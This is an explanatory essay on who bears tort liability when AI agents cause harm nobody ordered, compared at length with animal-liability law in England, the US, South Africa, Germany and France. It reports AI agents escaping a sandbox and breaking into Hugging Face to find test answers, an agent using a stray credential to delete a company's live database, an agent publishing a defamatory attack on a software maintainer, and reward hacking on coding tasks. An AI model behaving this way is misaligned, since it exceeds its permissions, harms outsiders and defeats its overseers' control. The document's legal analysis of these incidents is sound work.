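# Who is liable when an AI system causes harm outside its guardrails

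## Behaviour outside the guardrails and the people who might answer for it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little supervision of each step. Its guardrails are the instructions, training, permissions and technical limits that people rely on to keep its behaviour within bounds. Occasionally an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for and that its guardrails should have prevented, and somebody loses data, money or reputation as a result. Whether that person can recover the loss, and from whom, depends mainly on tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation for a civil wrong.

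The two candidates for liability that come up most often are the developer and the owner. The developer is the company that trains the AI model or builds the system and supplies it to others. The owner is the person or business that uses the system for its own purposes. Which of them should pay is unsettled. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

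### How an agent comes to do what nobody asked

Developers train a language model on a large amount of text, then set it tasks, score the results, and adjust the model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. This last stage is called reinforcement learning. Developers do not specify each step the model takes, as a programmer does with ordinary software. Because the score measures an outcome, the model may reach that outcome in a way that its developer never imagined or had expressly forbidden.

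Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a harmless old example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. In a newer and more serious example, an agent that OpenAI had set to recreate a piece of software found a previously unknown weakness in the testing system, copied the original program into its submission and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more frequent during one training run, and the training reinforced it.

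Instructions given after training correct a model's behaviour only weakly. A rule such as "do not delete anything without asking" reaches the model as text, alongside the task and everything else it has to process. The rule makes some outputs less likely, but not impossible. Permissions and technical limits are more reliable, since an agent without a password cannot open the account, but they block only the routes that somebody thought to block. Difficult tasks increase the risk. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort.

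The resulting behaviour is outside the guardrails whether it breaks an explicit rule or falls in a gap that no rule-writer noticed. A lawyer would care about the difference because a written prohibition is evidence that someone had already thought of the danger.

Misuse is a separate problem. If a fraudster tells an agent to empty strangers' bank accounts and the agent obeys, the fraudster intended the harm and is the obvious defendant. Ordinary software bugs are also different, because faulty code does what its author wrote, and an engineer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. A trained model has no such line, and the same instruction may produce good work many times and then, in slightly different circumstances, something disastrous. In practice these categories overlap. An agent often does its damage through an ordinary bug in someone else's software, and a person can set up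 an agent recklessly without wishing anyone harm.

### The parties, and the trouble with "owner"

Besides the developer and the owner, a case may involve the user who typed the request, who may be the owner, an employee or a customer. It may also involve an outside victim, who had no dealings with any of them, agreed to no terms of service, and may not learn that the agent exists until the damage is done. Outside victims depend on tort law, while businesses that bought services from one another have contracts, which may widen or narrow what they can claim.

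The word "owner" suggests more control than most owners have. A business that uses a hosted model rents access to a model running on the developer's computers. It can write instructions, decide which files and passwords the agent may access, and stop using the model, but it cannot retrain the model and has little means of inspecting it. Statutes often use the word "deployer" instead, which doesn't imply ownership. A person who downloads a model and runs it on a home computer comes closer to owning it in the everyday sense, but still did not train it.

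There may also be more than one developer. One company may train the model while another builds a product around it, adding its own instructions and tools, and sells that product to the business that uses it. Both companies influence how the agent behaves.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in tort must show a kind of harm that the law compensates and connect that harm to the defendant. Bodily injury and property damage readily qualify, but purely financial loss is harder to recover, particularly in negligence. The claimant must also establish a ground for holding the defendant responsible, and four such grounds matter for AI.

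Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Courts judge the defendant's conduct before the harm, so an owner who restricted the agent sensibly and checked its work may owe nothing, however much damage the agent did.

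Under strict liability, reasonable care is not a defence. The claimant must show that the rule covers that kind of case, such as harm from blasting, and that the activity caused the loss. Defendants do have some defences, and the victim's own fault may count.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be a fault in a single unit, an unsafe design, or a missing warning. Lawyers usually class this as strict liability, but American courts often judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so they still consider the maker's choices.

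Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else. An employer must compensate the victim of an employee's tort if the employee acted within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The doctrine fits AI awkwardly because it requires the employee to have committed a tort, and a computer program is not a legal person and cannot commit one.

A claimant may plead several of these at once, against several defendants. Three events in 2026 show how much the parties' roles can vary.

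### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke into its systems.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left off the filters it applies to the versions it sells, in order to measure their full ability. It relied instead on isolating the test computers, which had no direct connection to the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting program. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

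No person told the agents to do this. They had also begun leaving one another messages, which the test did not allow, and those messages and the models' written reasoning survive. One agent noted that its task was to attack the test target and not Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. Other agents refused to take part. Much of the activity came from tasks that the models could not do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. OpenAI found that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The activity did not improve the agents' scores.

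OpenAI has been candid about its own part. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what these meant. The company also had a system that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI concluded that the version in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By then, however, OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the finding is weak evidence of what the earlier version would have caught. The admission that OpenAI had a monitor and did not run it on these tests would be more useful to a claimant alleging negligence.

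Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, bore the loss. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace passwords and keys, and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. As of July 16, it did not know whose agents had gained access. OpenAI connected the incident to the test on July 20 and announced this the next day. The models had also used four accounts on four other services without permission.

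OpenAI both owned and developed the system, so the usual dispute between owner and developer does not arise here. A public interest law group, not the victim, sued OpenAI, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group relies on California's computer crime statute. Constantin reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) that it wants a court order to prevent another such hack. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

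### The deletion of PocketOS's data

PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in about nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

PocketOS had given the agent, which was made by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine job in a test copy of its system. When a password did not match, the agent looked for another without asking anyone. It found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live data at Railway, its hosting company. The deletion also removed Crane's access to the recent backups, so he had to use a copy that was three months old.

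Crane afterwards asked the agent for an explanation, and it produced the "confession" of his title, listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model's account of its own past conduct is more generated text, not a record of what caused the conduct. But if Crane is right that the rules match Cursor's published instructions and his own, the confession does show that the model had been given the prohibition. The rule it quoted was about destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the deletion was not a git command. The agent went against the plain purpose of the rule, but it is debatable whether it broke the rule as written.

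Here the owner was harmed first, then PocketOS's customers. On the Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. The permanent loss was smaller than he had feared. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, put the disruption at 30 hours, and Railway recovered the data. The remaining losses are the cost of the interruption and the repair work.

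Who was at fault is less clear. Crane blamed Cursor for the failure of guardrails it had advertised, and Railway for carrying out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation. He also complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a password of this type could do. Abdelwahab disputed this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower permissions did exist, but he conceded that the company's design had steered customers towards the broadest. He accepted that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, a precaution its website already had. The choices of at least four businesses therefore contributed, including those of PocketOS, the claimant. A court might well reduce PocketOS's compensation because it had left a powerful password where the agent could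 find it.

### The attack on an open-source maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a contribution from an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human to be involved in any new code and to understand it. The agent responded by researching him and publishing an article about him. Shambaugh recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the article accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised.

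Shambaugh's loss is reputational, which makes it hard to measure. A few days afterwards, he wrote that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side. A news site then covered the affair and attributed to him quotations that another AI system had made up.

At first he had nobody to hold responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, and nothing about the agent revealed whose computer it was on. Its owner eventually came forward, but anonymously, and described the project as a social experiment. The owner had told the agent to find and fix faults in scientific software and to write a blog about the work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the owner generally gave replies like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, but left the agent running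 for six days after it appeared. The owner also switched between models from several developers, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing.

The agent's only guardrails were a crude instruction not to be obnoxious and another not to leak private information. A file describing its personality contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the owner did not know when some of the more combative lines had been added.

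The only source for all this is an unidentified person with good reason to play down their own role. Shambaugh estimated from the evidence a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without its owner's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand, with no autonomous agent involved. These are one man's estimates, and the legal question depends on which explanation is correct. If the owner gave the order, this is misuse, and the agent was only a tool. If not, a court would have to decide what an owner owes to a stranger after releasing such an agent and choosing not to supervise it.

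### What the absence of an order might change

In each of these cases, somebody can truthfully, or at least plausibly, say "I never told it to do that". This may help an owner who could not have foreseen the behaviour. It may also help a developer, but it could count against them, because a system that does what nobody told it to do may be defective for that reason. If both the owner and the developer are excused, the victim bears the loss.

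Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how the group suing OpenAI relies on this section. A claimant must still establish negligence, a defect or some other ground of liability, and the section covers developers and users alike without settling how they should divide liability. In California, as elsewhere, it is still unsettled whether the fact that nobody intended or authorised the behaviour reduces the liability of the owner, the developer or both.

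## How the law treats harm done by an animal acting on instinct

Ireland's Law Reform Commission notes that an owner who commands a dog to attack someone may be liable in trespass, much as if the owner had struck the blow. Liability is harder to decide when the animal acted on its own. Some owners are held liable because the animal did what its kind naturally does, while others escape liability for the same reason, so these cases can be used to argue either for or against liability when an AI system causes harm that nobody ordered.

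### Wild animals and tame ones

English common law, which most American states inherited, sorted animals by species. Brett J gave the usual statement of the rule in *Applebee v Percy* (1874). The owner of a tiger or another animal fierce by nature was liable if it hurt someone, even without evidence of "scienter", the owner's knowledge that the animal was dangerous. If the animal was of a kind not usually ferocious, the victim had to show that the owner had notice of that particular animal's tendency to bite people.

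In *Filburn v People's Palace and Aquarium Co* (1890), the leading case on wild animals, an elephant on show in London attacked a man. The court held that whoever keeps such an animal does so at their own peril and must prevent it from doing harm. Neither careful handling nor a belief that the elephant was gentle would have given the exhibitors a defence.

Devlin J took the rule further in *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), a Queen's Bench Division case about a tame, trained circus elephant. Someone had brought a small dog into a booth at the circus funfair, against the rules. The dog upset the elephant, which knocked the booth down and injured a performer inside. The circus had to pay, although the elephant had shown no savagery and a third person had caused the trouble. But according to Casebriefs' summary of the judgment, an owner would not be liable if an elephant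 merely slipped and fell on someone.

Whether the law treats an animal as wild depends on how useful and familiar it is to people, as well as on how much damage it can do. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a camel at the zoo in Regent's Park crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) explains that the zoo won because experts testified that camels everywhere live in the service of people, which made the camel a domestic animal, and because the zoo had no reason to think this one would bite. A court in Upper Burma refused to apply *Filburn* to elephants. So many people there worked with elephants that it considered liability without proof of negligence or of a known vicious disposition "manifestly unjust".

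### When instinct excuses the owner

For domestic animals, the common law required that the animal have a dangerous propensity, meaning a tendency to do a particular kind of harm, and that the keeper know of it. Lawyers call this the "one bite" rule, on the theory that the first bite gives the owner notice. The name is slightly misleading, because an owner can learn of a dog's temper before it bites anyone. Mulheron mentions a father who was liable because his nine-year-old daughter knew of the animal's propensity.

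The propensity also had to be unusual for the kind of animal. In *Buckle v Holmes* (1926), a cat went onto a neighbour's land and killed his pigeons and bantams. The neighbour could not prove that the owner knew this cat was worse than other cats, so he argued that cats should count as wild animals where birds are concerned. The court thought the classification too long settled to change. According to the headnote, quoted in Alexi's *The case of cats and cats*, an owner is not liable for mischief a cat does "in following the common instincts of its kind". The owner would have been liable only for a known vicious tendency beyond those instincts.

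Bankes LJ also gave a practical reason, which appears in a Canadian judgment published by Animal Justice (1963). He wrote that a dog following its natural propensity to stray is not likely to do substantial damage in ordinary circumstances. This is a reasonable generalisation about dogs that stray into gardens, but it is much less persuasive for cats that attack pigeons, because their usual instinct causes the damage. The decision probably rests more on the age of the classification than on any calculation of harm.

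Another English court had already reached a similar result in a case about a tea-room cat. The cat fought with a customer's dog, and when the customer removed the dog, the cat sprang onto her shoulder and bit her arm. A jury awarded her £100. The tea-room owners won on appeal because she had not shown that they knew the cat was vicious, and the judges acknowledged that cats are naturally hostile to dogs.

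The excuse that an animal acted on instinct defeats only strict liability. An owner who carelessly lets a dog off its lead among small children can still be liable in negligence, even if the dog behaved normally. But Mulheron finds that English claimants injured by animals have usually failed to prove negligence, often because the animal had never behaved that way before.

### The American versions

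The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law known as Restatements, which courts often follow. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for harm that results from a dangerous propensity characteristic of its class. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they know or have reason to know that it has dangerous propensities abnormal to its class. The *Restatement (Third)* keeps the same division. A tiger's keeper is therefore strictly liable for harm caused by its ordinary instincts, while a bull's keeper is not. The commentary to the *Restatement (Second)* justifies the rule for bulls on the grounds that farmers need them for breeding and that the qualities that make them more dangerous than cows also make them useful.

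New York applied this logic unusually strictly. In *Bard v Jahnke* (2006), a dairy bull injured a carpenter working in its barn. The farmer had no warning that this bull was more dangerous than others, so he was not strictly liable, and the state's highest court ruled that victims could not sue the owner of a domestic animal for negligence either. Victims could therefore recover only by proving a vicious propensity, which LawFuel's *New York's Dual-Path Dog Bite Liability* describes as a natural inclination or habitual tendency to endanger others that the owner had reason to notice from the animal's earlier acts.

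The same court abandoned the bar on negligence claims in *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), after a dog bit a postal worker. *Court Overrules Bard and Restores Negligence Liability for Domestic Animal Attacks* (Russell and Mann, 2025) reports that the court reinstated both of the postal worker's claims. A victim in New York may now plead strict liability if the owner knew or should have known of the animal's propensity to cause harm, negligence if the owner took too little care, or both. The old bar shows the danger of accepting instinct as an excuse when strict liability is the only claim available, because the victim then bears the whole loss even if the owner was careless.

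Many state legislatures have abolished the "one free bite" rule. Section 3342 of California's Civil Code, for example, makes a dog's owner liable to anyone the dog bites in a public place, or in a private place where the victim was lawfully present. The owner is liable regardless of the dog's past behaviour, what the owner knew of it, or whether biting was natural for that dog in that situation. But the section covers only bites, so someone knocked over by a friendly dog must rely on the ordinary common law.

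### The English statute and the horses that bolted

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the common law rules of strict liability for harm done by animals. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. The keeper may be the animal's owner or the person who possesses it. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely to cause severe damage. The keeper is liable even if they took precautions or did not know of the danger.

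Section 2(2) covers all other animals, and nearly all the litigation arises under it. The claimant must prove three things, which the Act labels (a), (b) and (c).

Requirement (a) is met if the damage is of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it. Judges read "likely" as "reasonably to be expected", which is easier to prove than "more probable than not". A collision with a horse usually meets the requirement because of the animal's weight, but a fall from one may not. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), two appeal judges doubted that severe injury was likely, after an expert agreed that hundreds of riders fall off every week and suffer nothing worse than bruising and strains.

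Instinct matters under requirement (b), which concerns the source of the danger. The likelihood or severity of the damage must be due to characteristics "not normally found in animals of the same species", or not normally found "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".

Requirement (c) is that the keeper actually knew of those characteristics, though general knowledge of the species is enough. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a placid horse with no history of rearing reared on a road and fell on its young rider. The owners were liable because, as experienced keepers, they knew that any horse of that kind could rear.

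The test case on requirement (b) was *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. One night in August 1996, something terrified three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley in Devon, though nobody ever found out what. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to a dual carriageway, where one of them hit a car and seriously injured the driver, Hossein Mirvahedy. The trial judge found the fencing adequate for "these normally docile horses" (quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001)), so the negligence claim failed. The Henleys conceded requirement (a) and did not contest the judge's finding on (c). The remaining question was whether keepers are strictly liable when a frightened horse behaves as any frightened horse would.

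There were two ways to read the words about particular times and circumstances. The House of Lords named each reading after an earlier appeal, as the judge in *Bodey v Hall* (2011) later recorded. On the *Breedon* reading, which the Henleys needed, the words only close a loophole. The owner of a dog that bites people all the time might argue that biting is normal in dogs, because a bitch will bite to protect her pups. The words would stop that argument, since this dog bites when it has no pups to protect. But an animal that behaves as others of its species would in the same circumstances is a normal animal, and its keeper would not be strictly liable.

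On the *Cummings* reading, the words describe another kind of dangerous animal, one that is normal for its species but whose species becomes dangerous at certain times. The guard dog in *Cummings v Granger* (1977), an Alsatian defending a scrapyard at night, was one. So were the Henleys' horses, since horses do not normally crash through fences and ignore obstacles in their path, but do so when terrified.

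The House of Lords chose the *Cummings* reading by three votes to two, and the Henleys lost. Lord Hobhouse reasoned that the Act is based on the assumption that domesticated animals are not normally dangerous. In his view, requirement (b) covers cases where that assumption is false, either because one animal departs from the norm for its species or because special circumstances make a normal animal dangerous. Lord Walker accepted that the panicking horse was "acting in an entirely natural way", but held that it was still a danger to drivers.

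Lord Nicholls, also in the majority, saw policy arguments on both sides. People who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should perhaps bear the risk. But the ordinary habits of common animals are part of the "normal give and take of life", and perhaps everybody should put up with them. He thought that Parliament should make the choice and had done so in the Act.

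The trial judge had already noticed the main weakness of the *Cummings* reading, which is that "all times and all circumstances can be said to be 'particular'". If so, nearly any harmful act will satisfy requirement (b), either because it was abnormal for the species or because it was normal in the circumstances. Lord Nicholls conceded that most, but not all, dangerous behaviour would meet the requirement. If a cow stumbles and falls on someone, its keeper is not strictly liable, because the danger comes from the cow's size and weight, which all cows have at all times.

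Lord Slynn and Lord Scott dissented. Lord Scott would have confined strict liability to keepers who knew that their animal had abnormal characteristics, and left harm from normal behaviour to the law of negligence. He also pointed out that requirement (c) has the awkward result that an experienced keeper is liable because he knows how horses behave in a panic, while a novice who knows nothing about horses may escape liability.

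Lord Scott's view is close to that of the Law Commission, the official body whose 1967 report led to the Act. The Commission recommended strict liability for someone who knowingly keeps a savage Alsatian, because that person creates the same special risk as someone who keeps a tiger, but not for the keeper of a frightened horse. Parliament changed the wording of the Commission's draft significantly, however, so the report is a weak guide to what the Act means. The majority's reading fits the Act's wording at least as well as Lord Scott's, but it has had little support as policy. Mulheron quotes one appeal judge who called the section "grotesque" and another who could not see what purpose requirement (b) now serves.

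Later cases show how fine the distinctions have become. In the High Court case *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), two horses had got out of their field before dawn and onto a fast road near Esher. A taxi hit one of them, a mare called Lowri, and an 18-year-old passenger suffered a severe brain injury. The judge concluded from the damage to the taxi that Lowri had been calm and standing still, or nearly so. The passenger's claim against Lowri's owner failed because the harm was due to a large, heavy animal being in the wrong place and not to panic, even though a calm horse on a dark road is hardly safer for drivers than a frightened one. The passenger had separately resolved her claims against the taxi driver and the business that kept the horses.

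A claim can also fail when the animal's state of mind is uncertain. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes a rider who lost a claim over a fall from a horse that swerved on the gallops. The judge would find only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, and felt a need to avoid it. A claim over unprecedented behaviour may fail because the keeper did not know the animal might behave that way. In *McKenny v Foster* (2008), a cow that had just lost her calf climbed a high gate and jumped a 12-foot cattle grid before a car hit her. Her agitation was natural, but neither the farmer nor anyone else had known a cow to jump like that, so the farmer was not liable.

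Keepers have a defence to liability under section 2 if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault, if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk or, in some circumstances, if the victim was trespassing. Compensation is reduced if the victim was partly to blame. Section 3 sets a separate rule for dogs that kill or injure livestock. Their keepers are strictly liable, and the claimant does not have to prove that the dog was abnormal or that anyone knew of its habits. The fact that dogs chase sheep by instinct does not excuse the keeper.

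### Roman law and its descendants

Roman law held owners liable for damage done by their domesticated animals. The claim, called the *actio de pauperie*, goes back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code. An owner could originally settle it by handing over the animal. That option no longer exists, but the claim survives in South Africa, where the victim does not have to show that the owner was careless or knew the animal had a dangerous tendency.

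For the owner to be liable, the animal must have acted *contra naturam sui generis*, "contrary to the nature of its kind". The courts do not read this literally, since dogs naturally bite and a literal reading would excuse most dog bites. *Van Meyeren v Cloete* (2020), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa, explains that the standard is the gentle behaviour people expect of a well-behaved domestic animal, a human standard "far more refined" than what is literally natural to the species. An animal that attacks out of inner excitement or vice falls below that standard. The owner is not liable if the animal acted because of fright, pain or provocation, as any other would have done, because it has not then acted against its nature.

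In a South African case, three dogs, mostly pit bull terrier, escaped from a garden in Port Elizabeth and attacked Gerald Cloete, a gardener and refuse collector who was walking past. He lost an arm. The dogs' owner argued that an intruder must have forced the gate, and that he should not be liable for a stranger's negligence. The court doubted that there had been an intruder, but ruled that the owner would be liable even if there had, because an open gate gave the dogs an opportunity to attack but did not cause them to do so. The owner would not have been liable if someone had provoked the dogs, or if he had left them with another person who negligently failed to control them. The court thought it just that the owner should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim.

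In England the Henleys were liable because their horses had been frightened, but in South Africa that fright could have been a defence. The owner there must prove that the animal did not act against its nature, though, and nobody knew what had frightened the Henleys' horses.

Germany and France rely much less on ideas of normal behaviour. Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the keeper of an animal liable if it kills or injures someone or damages property. German courts require the harm to come from a risk specific to animals, by which they usually mean an animal's unpredictable and independent behaviour. This includes natural behaviour, and a bolting horse is a standard example. An animal that is only obeying its handler does not present this risk, so any liability depends on what the handler did.

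The German section has an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's profession, business or livelihood. The keeper of such an animal is not liable if they prove that they supervised it with proper care, or that the damage would have happened even with proper care. A farmer whose dairy cow gets out can therefore use careful fencing as a defence, but the owner of a pet dog cannot rely on careful training. This treats commercial keepers more leniently than pet owners, though one might expect the reverse from a law about risk. The exception reflects the importance of working animals to its drafters' livelihoods.

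French law has the simplest rule. Article 1243 of the Civil Code makes the owner of an animal, or the person using it, liable for the damage it causes, even if it had strayed or escaped. Courts do not ask whether the animal behaved normally, and proof of reasonable care is no defence. Defendants can rely on *force majeure*, an outside event that they could neither foresee nor resist, and the victim's own fault can reduce or exclude compensation. Because liability follows control, an owner who hands the animal to someone else to use or look after may also transfer the liability to that person.

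The table shows how each of these rules treats instinct. Under all of them, an owner who escapes strict liability may still be liable for negligence.

| Rule | What counts as instinct | Who pays | What defence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law, wild animals | The dangerous nature of the species, which the keeper is presumed to know | The keeper | The victim's own fault or acceptance of the risk |
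| Common law, domestic animals | Habits common to the kind, which excuse the keeper | The keeper, if aware of an abnormal propensity; otherwise the victim | No knowledge of the propensity; the victim's own fault |
| California's dog-bite statute | Makes no difference | The dog's owner | The victim was there unlawfully or was at fault |
| *Animals Act 1971*, section 2(2) | Dangerous behaviour normal only at certain times, which counts against the keeper | A keeper who knew the animal or its species could behave that way | The victim's fault or acceptance of the risk; sometimes trespass |
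| South Africa, *actio de pauperie* | A reaction to fright, pain or provocation, which excuses; an unprovoked attack is "contrary to nature" | The owner | The victim was there unlawfully; another person in charge was negligent |
| Germany, section 833 | Unpredictable, independent behaviour, natural or not | The keeper | For working animals, proof of proper care; the victim's fault may reduce compensation |
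| France, article 1243 | Makes no difference | The owner or user in control | *Force majeure*; the victim's fault |

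## The case for treating an AI system's unexpected behaviour as instinct

If a horse bolts and causes a crash, its keeper may be legally liable even though nobody told the horse to bolt. The instinct argument is that when an AI system causes harm nobody asked for, its behaviour resembles an animal's instinct, so its owner should be liable as an animal's keeper would be.

The argument has no clear originator. Writers who compare AI systems with animals mostly discuss unpredictability, autonomy or domestication, and do not seem to use the word "instinct". The argument here is therefore a reconstruction from their proposals, which go back at least to 2009, and some of these writers would reject parts of it.

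### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the fact that an AI agent acts by itself, as a horse does and a hammer does not. It chooses its own steps towards a goal and may take a harmful one while its owner is asleep. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, followed its owner's instructions to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. Its code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, which Shambaugh treats as evidence that no person was directing it.

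The system's dispositions also come from somewhere other than the owner's orders. An owner who tells an agent to fix software faults has not told it to shame the people who reject the fixes. If it does so, the tendency probably came from the developer's training, perhaps combined with written instructions on another subject. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, similarly distinguishes harm that results from human design, such as faulty code, from harm that results from an AI system's own judgment, which people influence but do not design. In much the same way, keepers can influence their animals' temper but did not create it.

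*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) calls AI systems "judgment-proof", the legal term for a defendant from whom a successful claimant could collect nothing. A dog is also judgment-proof, so when either causes harm, any compensation has to come from a person or a company.

The owner chose to have the system and benefits from it. The argument depends most on this step, because the others show only that somebody other than the system must pay. The step claims that it is unfair for one person to enjoy the benefits of something risky while strangers who get nothing from it bear part of the risk. Rathbun's owner ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and gave it accounts of its own so that it could not leak the owner's personal data. The owner had evidently considered their own risk, but did much less to protect strangers.

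Under this argument, the owner of an AI system should pay for harm it causes as an animal's keeper does. But some rules make keepers pay for any harm, while others make them pay only if they were careless or knew of the danger. The argument therefore can't be used to decide an actual case until somebody chooses a rule.

The philosopher John Danaher pointed out in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that comparing robots to animals helps answer anyone who thinks a machine's autonomy excuses the people behind it. The law already holds people liable for animals that act on their own, so autonomy alone cannot excuse them.

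### From "robots as animals" to Pomeranians and wolves

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu set out a "Robots as Animals" framework in 2009. In a passage that Danaher quotes, they proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for "negligent supervision" of the machine, like the owner of a domesticated animal. Under this rule, an owner who supervised the machine carefully would not be liable, however much harm it did.

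In 2010 Kelley, Schaerer and two colleagues revised the framework to separate dangerous robots from safe ones. They suggested that dangerous robots might be banned or restricted, as dangerous dogs are. Lior notes that they also considered robots more predictable than wild animals. That view was reasonable when people wrote most robots' instructions by hand, but it is doubtful for agents built on trained language models.

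The lawyer Matt Scherer added the older division between wild and tame animals. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016), an essay republished by the Future of Life Institute, he imagines a farmer's pet, either a wolf or a Chihuahua, killing a neighbour's chickens. Scherer suggested treating particularly risky AI systems, such as autonomous weapons, like the wolf, and systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record like the Chihuahua. He also compared AI systems to corporations, employees, children and prisoners, and did not choose among the five comparisons.

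Scherer would let a good safety record move an AI system into the more lenient class, whereas English law treats a circus elephant as a wild animal however long it behaves well. Scherer's approach would reward developers for making safer systems, but it could leave the first person harmed by a system with a good record without compensation.

Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School developed a more elaborate version with his colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. Their "Canine Agentic Framework", which he explained in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, rates AI agents on domesticity and dangerousness. Domesticity is the agent's relationship to a responsible person and how far anyone can control it. Dangerousness is how much harm it could do, so an agent with access to money, for example, is much more dangerous. The idea comes from medieval England. According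 to Farrar (2026) in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the law there regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, while people tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves.

The two scales produce four types. The examples come from Weinstock's interview and Farrar's article.

| Type | Danger | Accountable owner | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour; a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips |
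| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; systems that prioritise emergency patients or drive cars |
| Fox | Low | No | The agent that attacked Shambaugh; a freely available model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that can empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet; OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face |

Two of these examples seem misclassified. Weinstock describes the agent that attacked Shambaugh as having no owner, but it had an owner whom Shambaugh could not identify. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI was running the test and has acknowledged that the models were its own. In animal law, an escaped tiger still has a keeper. If a pit bull counted as a wolf once its owner lost control of it, owners would escape liability in just the cases where victims most need somebody to sue.

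Weinstock's remedy for anonymity is more useful than the label. He suggests that a bank's website might refuse entry to any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner. Shambaugh's project already had a similar rule. *The AI agent that bit back*, an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, says the project required a human contact who could take responsibility for each contribution. Shambaugh has since called for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable.

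The framework does not specify what an owner must have known or done to be liable. Weinstock advises anyone bitten by a Pomeranian to sue its owner, but at common law that claim fails unless the owner was careless or knew the dog was prone to biting.

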